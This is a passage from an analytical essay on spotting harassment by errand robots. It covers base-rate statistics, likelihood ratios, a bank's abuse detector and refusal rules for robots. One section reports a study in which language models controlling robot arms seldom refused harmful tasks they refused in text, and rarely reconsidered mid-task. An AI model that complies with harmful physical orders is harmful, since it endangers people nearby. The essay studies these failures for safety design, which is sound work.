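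Protection has to begin before anyone looks for a pattern. Alshehri and colleagues divide abuse through smart homes into four phases: acquiring the device, recognising the abuse, acting on it, and living apart. During set-up, a device could ask the owner whether other people live in the home and involve them, though this relies on the owner telling the truth. To help people recognise abuse, the device could make a sound when somebody uses it remotely. A robot could go further and name the person who sent it every time it visits, in an announcement that the owner cannot switch off.

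A victim who decides to act needs evidence, and she often has to get it without her partner knowing. The manufacturer could keep a copy of the log that the owner can't delete and let each adult in the home see the entries about them. But each safeguard can also help the abuser, and Azeem and colleagues warn that changes to a robot may bring new harms. A jealous husband could use a permanent log to see where she was. Notifying the owner that she has asked for the log could be worse. Research cited by Alshehri and colleagues found that abusers tend to become more aggressive when they are about to lose control.

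After a separation, the person who keeps the robot must be able to remove a former partner's access without that partner's approval. But if this is too easy, an abuser can use the same procedure to lock the victim out first. Account records show who bought the robot, but the company can't tell from them which partner is the abuser. It may have to ask for outside evidence, such as a court order, which many victims don't have when they first need help.

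### A lower limit on mistakes

Better records can expose some false signals, but there is a mathematical limit to how well any rule can do with a given record. Let A be the set of records that a rule flags as persecutory. Write P(A) for the share of service series whose records fall in A, and Q(A) for the share of persecutory series whose records do. The false-alarm rate is then P(A), and the miss rate is 1 − Q(A). Their sum is

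P(A) + 1 − Q(A) = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)].

To make the sum as small as possible, the operator has to choose the set A for which Q(A) exceeds P(A) by the most. Statisticians call this largest possible difference the *total variation distance* between the two kinds of record. It is 0 if both kinds of series produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record ever comes from both. So for every rule,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

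As an invented example, suppose that 30% of service series and 60% of harassment series exceed seven visits a week. An operator that knows only whether a series exceeded seven visits a week can choose among four fixed rules.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag series that exceed seven | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Flag every series | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flag no series | 0 | 1 | 1 |
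| Flag series that do not exceed seven | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The distance is 0.3, so the sum can't fall below 0.7. Deciding some of the series by coin flip only averages these rules. More sophisticated software has the same limit if its only input is this yes or no.

A more detailed record can lower the limit. Suppose half of the service series and 10% of the persecutory ones never exceed three visits a week. If the operator flags every series that exceeds three, it gets 50% false alarms and 10% misses, which add up to 0.6. The counts already contained this information, but it was lost by asking only about seven visits. This is a good reason to store visit times instead of a verdict on them.

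The lowest sum may also require more false alarms than an operator can tolerate. Suppose the operator accepts false alarms in only 5% of service series and still knows only whether each series exceeded seven. It could then flag only one in six, chosen at random, of the series that did. It would catch 10% of the persecutory series and miss 90%, for a sum of 0.95.

If the two kinds of record match exactly, the distance is 0 and the sum is at least 1, which is no better than ignoring the log and tossing a coin. The records for the flatmate and for the daughter who worries about her father would nearly match if each sent the robot once a day at the same hour and neither recipient had yet objected. A better model couldn't tell the two cases apart from the same logs. Someone would need new evidence, which they could get most simply by asking the two men.

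In practice, an operator would have trouble estimating the distance between records of service and records of harassment. It would need a collection of past series that staff had investigated, and that collection would probably include harassment that staff had mistaken for service. These mistakes would tend to make the two kinds of record look more alike than they are. The distance can also shrink after the operator publishes its rules, because harassers can adapt to them and most clinics have no reason to change.

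### What a harasser gives up by imitating service

But a harasser who wants his record to match a service's has to behave like one, at least in the respects the operator records. He has to make an ordinary number of visits, avoid choosing the worst moments, and stop when the recipient tells him to. In the invented building, stopping when told would have reduced the flatmate's visits from 32 to eight. If he had also stayed at three a week, the man would have received six before objecting. Six unwanted knocks are annoying, but they are a much smaller wrong than the campaign the flatmate planned.

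A rule that misses a harasser may therefore still make him less harmful, if the operator records the things that hurt people. If the operator checked only the wording of orders, the flatmate could copy a polite clinic's wording perfectly and still send the robot 15 times a week.

Whether the reply holds depends on which service the harasser imitates. The clinic made 56 visits in four weeks, far more than the flatmate, so a harasser would gain if he could pass for a clinic. This is another reason to require confirmation for frequent visits. The reply also fails when a single delivery does the damage. Whoever sent the pizza to Judge McConnell needed only one ordinary order, so having to look like a normal customer did not hinder him.

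The recipient's reply is least reliable as evidence when the recipient is afraid to object. A wife who expects her husband to punish her for objecting won't tell the household robot to stop, so he can keep sending it to her for years at a reasonable frequency.

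## Combining the markers and deciding what to do

Any single marker can mislead an operator. A courier who needs a signature can arrive just after the man in flat 30 gets home, as the former flatmate does, and a daughter's daily visits to her father have no confirmed reason. Even a very accurate marker, used alone, would mostly flag innocent requesters, because so few series are harassment.

### Why most flags are wrong

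Suppose a company runs 100,000 series, of which 100 are persecutory, a *base rate* of 0.1%. Suppose also that a marker appears in 90% of persecutory series and 1% of service series. It would flag 90 of the 100 persecutory series and 999 of the 99,900 service series, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

We can add another marker, which appears in 80% of persecutory series and 2% of service series. We assume the two are independent within each kind of series, meaning the presence of one doesn't change the chance of the other.

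| What the operator flags | Persecutory series flagged | Service series flagged | Share of flags that are right | Persecutory series missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series with the 90% marker | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
| Series with the 80% marker | 80 | 1,998 | 4% | 20 |
| Series with both | 72 | 20 | 78% | 28 |
| Series with either | 98 | 2,977 | 3% | 2 |

Requiring both markers removes nearly all the false alarms but raises the misses from 10 to 28. In medicine, this rule is called "believe the negative", and accepting either marker is called "believe the positive", according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

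People who guard computer networks have the same difficulty, since few users are intruders. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on an intrusion detector. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) estimated that, under its assumptions, a detector needs a rate of about 1 in 100,000. With the figures assumed here, the 90% marker would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,100 for half its flags to be right.

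### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a marker is how many times more often it appears in persecutory series than in service series. For the two markers above, the ratios are 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. Before anyone checks a marker, the odds that a series is persecutory are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. If the markers are independent, the operator can multiply these odds by both ratios:

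(1 / 999) × 90 × 40 ≈ 3.6.

Odds of 3.6 to 1 equal a probability of 78%. A missing marker also changes the probability. If a series has the 90% marker but lacks the other, the operator multiplies by 0.20 / 0.98 instead of 40, and the probability falls to about 2%.

The multiplication overstates the evidence when two markers share a cause. For example, a refusal can make a courier's robot come back more often without any harassment. If 30% of the service series with the 90% marker also show the other marker, instead of 2%, then requiring both leaves about 300 false alarms, and only 72 of 372 flags (19%) are right. Once the operator knows about the refusal, the other marker has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7.

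Harassers may also respond to a refusal by sending the robot more often, which would make the markers coincide in persecutory series as well. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this effect in medical tests. When two tests tend to agree, the later one detects more of the cases that the earlier one detected and fewer of those it missed. This overlap can help only a little here, because the 80% marker appears in 80 persecutory series. Requiring both markers can therefore catch at most 80, and even then 79% of the flags would be wrong.

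*Honey authenticity*, an article about forensic reports on food, suggests the cautious approach of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. An operator that sees a refusal and then an increase should likewise count only one of them, unless it can show that the refusal didn't cause the increase.

Repeated signs of the same kind need similar care. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating a weak test can eventually give an accurate diagnosis, but only if the results are independent given the patient's true condition. The 24 visits after the man withdrew consent may all have happened because nobody passed on what he said. An operator that gave each visit a modest likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied the ratios would get a combined ratio of almost 17 million from what may be a single clerical failure.

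### How a bank looks for abusive payments

An Australian bank already searches for harassment among millions of ordinary transactions. Bank transfers can carry a short message, and some people use them to reach a person who has blocked every other channel. Commonwealth Bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) describes a man who sent his former partner a few hundred payments totalling about $2.38. She had already moved house and blocked his number and social media accounts.

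*Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues, 2023) describes the bank's detector, which scores each pair of sender and recipient over a month. A single payment contains too little information, since "I love you" is an ordinary message between a couple but not when it arrives every five minutes after the recipient has asked the sender to stop. Scoring everything a customer sends would dilute the evidence, because abusers often harass only one of the many people they pay. A series in a robot's log is the same kind of unit as a month of payments between one sender and one recipient.

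The bank trained the model on 1,039 pairs, of which domestic violence experts had labelled 283 highly abusive. Using only payment records, such as amounts and the number of payments a day, the model found 67% of the abusive pairs, and 58% of its flags were right. When the researchers added the wording of the messages and the recipient's replies, these figures rose to 74% and 68%. An errand robot says the same sentence at every visit, so its operator would have to rely mostly on the weaker kind of information, such as the number of visits a day.

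In that sample, 27% of the pairs were abusive, compared with fewer than 0.0005% of the bank's cases in an ordinary month. At that monthly rate, even if the two independent markers above had a combined likelihood ratio of 3,600, fewer than 2% of the cases they flagged would be abusive. Nobody knows the base rate for errand robots, and an operator that guesses it wrongly will misjudge how likely each flag is to be correct.

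The bank deals with this by ranking the pairs by score, and specialists review the highest-scoring ones first. In a test on data from February 2022, 35 of the top 50 pairs were highly abusive, and the first mistake was the 26th pair. The researchers did not check the pairs further down, so they don't know how many cases the model missed.

### A score, a fixed rule or a person

A robot company could build a similar ranking from a points score. Each marker's points can be the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. In base 10, the two invented markers are worth 1.954 and 1.602 points, and every series starts at −3.000 because of the base rate. The total is 0.556, which gives the same odds of 3.6 to 1.

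A score can use several weak signs and pick out a series in which the recipient has never dared to object. But nobody seems to have measured these ratios for errand robots, so the first weights would be guesses. A score also lets one sign cancel another, so a real prescription and a steady timetable might outweigh "do not come again". Adding up the duties in EthEl, the medication reminder system, would create the same fault.

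A fixed rule avoids this fault. Under the rule proposed here, the series ends when the recipient withdraws consent, unless a listed exception applies. The operator doesn't need a base rate, because it doesn't have to decide whether the requester is a harasser. Even if the requester is kind, the operator has only ended visits that the recipient didn't want. People can also know in advance what the robot will do when they tell it to stop.

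The list of exceptions should be short. It could include a visit that an official has legal authority to order, a return visit that care staff have specifically approved for someone who can't make the decision, and renewed consent from the recipient. The rule fails to protect someone who is too frightened to say "stop".

A human reviewer can telephone the recipient and understand why a murdered man's name on a pizza order matters, but human review is slow and expensive. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing the 1,089 flags from the 90% marker would take 272 hours, while reviewing the 92 cases that both markers flagged would take 23. Reviewers also disagree. The experts who labelled the bank's payments had an agreement score of 87%, even with a written definition of high-risk abuse.

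The robot should use the fixed rule to decide whether to knock again, because that decision can't wait. Staff should use the score to choose which of the remaining series to review first, but they should decide for themselves what to do about the requester, because a false accusation or a wrongly closed account can do serious harm.

### A checklist for refusing orders

Robots already have a well-known procedure into which the fixed rule could fit. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, gave a small humanoid robot five conditions to check before accepting an order:

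- Knowledge: it knows how to do the task.
- Ability: it is physically able to do it.
- Timing: it can do it now.
- Role: its social role obliges it to obey this person.
- Norms: the task breaks no principle.

The program combines role and norms in one logical rule. The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to do so and nothing permits it to decline. A superior's wish creates the obligation, and possible harm to anyone permits the robot to decline.

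In a demonstration, a person told a robot at the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot refused because its sonar found no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, the robot accepted the promise and walked. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into falling.

The flatmate's 32nd order would pass all five checks. The robot knows how to knock, can reach flat 30 and has time. It works for a company that accepts the flatmate's orders, and no sensible norm forbids asking a man whether he needs anything. The program checks each order separately, so the previous 31 don't affect the result.

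A history of orders requires at least three more checks:

- Consent: no withdrawal of consent is in force between this requester and this recipient, or a listed exception applies.
- Completion: the task is not already finished.
- Series: this visit, added to all the earlier ones, still fits the stated purpose.

The first of these fits into the existing logic with one extra line:

withdrawn(recipient, requester) and no listed exception ⇒ the robot may decline the visit.

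Permission to decline is enough, because the original rule then no longer makes the robot adopt the goal. The operator also has to control who can supply an exception. In the demonstration, the person giving the order removed the objection with a promise. If the robot allowed this at flat 30, the flatmate could cancel the man's withdrawal by writing "he'll be glad to see you". Sarathy and colleagues add that a robot needs to represent whether people can consent and whether they have done so voluntarily, with the information they need.

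### Newer work on robots that refuse

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, distinguishes rejecting a command from judging the plan behind it. A guide robot might recognise that it could take the next turn safely but that the route leads to a crossing its user can't manage, so it proposes another route. Mirsky's model ends with *mediation*, in which the robot offers an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the command. She also thinks an effective agent needs memory across separate interactions. This is closer to what flat 30 requires, although the errand robot has to look back over a month of visits rather than ahead along a route.

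Much of this work is about protecting the person who gives the orders. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), for example, uses game theory to model a machine that may disobey its human leader to keep the leader safe. At flat 30, someone other than the person giving the orders needs protection.

That difference matters when a requester tries to overrule a refusal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a user who accepts liability should be able to override a refusal based on ethics, social norms or law, but not one that protects the surroundings, including people nearby, because those people haven't had the chance to consent to the risk. The flatmate's visits would probably count as antisocial, so under this proposal he could continue them by accepting liability. But the man behind the door hasn't had the chance to consent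 either, which is a good reason to deny the flatmate that power.

Slavkovik and colleagues also point out that questioning every order would make a machine inefficient. The operator can reduce this inefficiency by checking for a withdrawal with every order, which takes one database lookup, and reviewing the whole series only when a marker passes a threshold.

These checks should run in ordinary software before a language model receives the order. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven recent models that refuse harmful requests in text also refuse them when controlling a robot. The five tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a doll. The models refused 73% of requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but did not refuse in any of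 its trials on a real robot.

Of 214 safety refusals on the real robot, only 12 came in the middle of a task. The researchers take this as a sign that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. Each task was a single order involving a physical danger, given in only one wording, so the tasks don't measure how a model would handle repeated visits. Still, a model that seldom reconsiders during one task seems unlikely to notice a change over four weeks.

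Asking a question can be better than refusing outright. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) trained simulated robots that could comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Without clarification and alternatives, the robots' F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary refusals, fell from 0.81 to 0.46, and unsafe compliance rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. But the simulation assumes that each clarification halves the noise in the robot's estimate of risk, and a spiteful requester's answer could make that estimate worse.

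### From a question to a full stop

An operator has several choices between obeying and closing an account.

| Response | When it fits | Cost if the series is a service | Danger if it is persecutory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the recipient | Any marker looks unusual | One more interruption | The requester may be listening |
| Ask the requester for a reason | The order has no end date, or the visits have increased | A few minutes of his time | He may guess that the recipient complained |
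| Slow down | Visits are frequent but not urgent, and nobody has objected | Help arrives late | The knocks continue |
| Pause | A reply may be a withdrawal, or staff are investigating | The recipient may miss a dose | The requester may notice and use another route |
| Refer to a person | The answers conflict, or somebody may be in danger | Staff time | Visits continue unless the robot also pauses |

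Once the recipient has asked for the visits to end, the robot should stop visiting rather than visit less often, because even one visit a week goes against that request.

How sure the operator needs to be depends on the response. Let p be the probability that a series is persecutory, B the harm a response would prevent if it is, and C the harm the response would cause if it isn't. The response is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

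p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a wrongly placed call to a recipient does one-fiftieth of the harm that a justified call prevents. The threshold for calling is then 1/51, or about 2%, so a series with the 90% marker, which has an 8% probability of being harassment, justifies a call. If wrongly closing an account does nine times the harm that a justified closure prevents, the threshold is 90%, and even a series with both markers, at 78%, falls short. These weights are invented, and putting numbers on fear or a missed tablet is partly a moral judgement, so the formula is mainly useful for showing why one flag can justify asking a question without justifying a punishment.

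Medication reminders are the clearest reason not to pause every flagged series. Pausing everything the 90% marker flags would interrupt 999 services to stop 90 campaigns. If a tenth of those services were medication reminders, about 100 patients would lose their reminders. For these patients, the operator should arrange for a nurse or the clinic to take over the reminders before the robot stops, unless the patient has withdrawn consent.

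*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a related dilemma in computer security. Acting on every alarm is wasteful when intruders are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on waiting. A robot company can wait before judging a requester if it pauses non-urgent visits in the meantime.

### Whom to tell first

Asking for a reason may be enough to stop a thoughtless requester. In another experiment described in Scientific American, people had to tell a robot to knock down a tower it had just built. Everyone gave the order when the robot complied. When it protested, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. None of them had a grudge against anybody, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the flatmate would respond.

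The same question can put a recipient in danger. If staff write to an abusive husband that his wife finds the visits distressing, he learns she has talked to them. Leontjeva and colleagues warn that both acting and failing to act can be dangerous in such cases. The operator should speak to the recipient first, alone if possible, and find out whether contacting the requester is safe. If she says a sudden stop would make him violent, staff may have to let the visits continue while she gets help.

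The bank can help the recipient directly by setting up a new safe account and unlinking the old one from her phone number or email address, so that the sender can no longer use these to pay her (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). It may also send him a warning letter, remove his digital banking for three months or, in extreme cases, close his accounts. In a pilot scheme in New South Wales, the bank would report repeated abuse to police only after the recipient agreed.

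Another Australian bank, Westpac, blocked 24,000 payments and told the customers to change the wording, according to Banking Day. Changing the wording would achieve nothing at flat 30, where it was polite from the start.

An operator can make questions to requesters less revealing by asking them routinely. If every private series without an end date prompts the same question after two weeks, the requester can't infer that somebody complained. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) suggests that a robot check whether an interpretation of an order is permissible before mentioning it in a question. For example, asking the flatmate whether he would prefer morning visits implies that visits can continue. Staff could instead write that the company no longer accepts his orders for that address. He may still guess why, but the message doesn't quote the man or reveal whether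 he is at home.

### Deciding about flats 12 and 30

Under the fixed rule, the visits to flat 30 end at the end of the second week because no exception applies. The table includes later figures only because the invented operator ignored the man's request, but they show what staff would find if they reviewed the case after four weeks.

| Marker | Flat 12, the clinic | Flat 30, the former flatmate | How much it should count |
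|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 56 of 56 visits have a confirmed reason | 0 of 32 | Good evidence for the clinic, weak evidence against the flatmate |
| Refusal and withdrawal | 4 refusals, no withdrawal | 24 visits after a withdrawal | Decides that the visits must end, but is evidence of the flatmate's purpose only if he knew |
| Singling out | As many visits as nine similar patients get | 32 visits, against one to each of four acquaintances | Little, because private requesters often visit only one person |
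| Frequency and increase | 14 visits every week | 3, 5, 9 and 15, with a probability of about 0.0035 if the rate was constant | Moderate, but not independent if the withdrawal caused the increase |
| Timing | Two fixed times a day | 18 of 24 visits within 15 minutes of his return, against about two expected in a three-hour evening period | Strong if it follows his actual return rather than a shared routine |
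| **Decision** | Continue until the prescription ends, and ask the clinic to check the four refused doses | End the visits at once, keep the log, speak to the man alone, and block further orders from the flatmate. Staff then decide whether to close his account, giving most weight to orders he places after learning that the visits have ended | |
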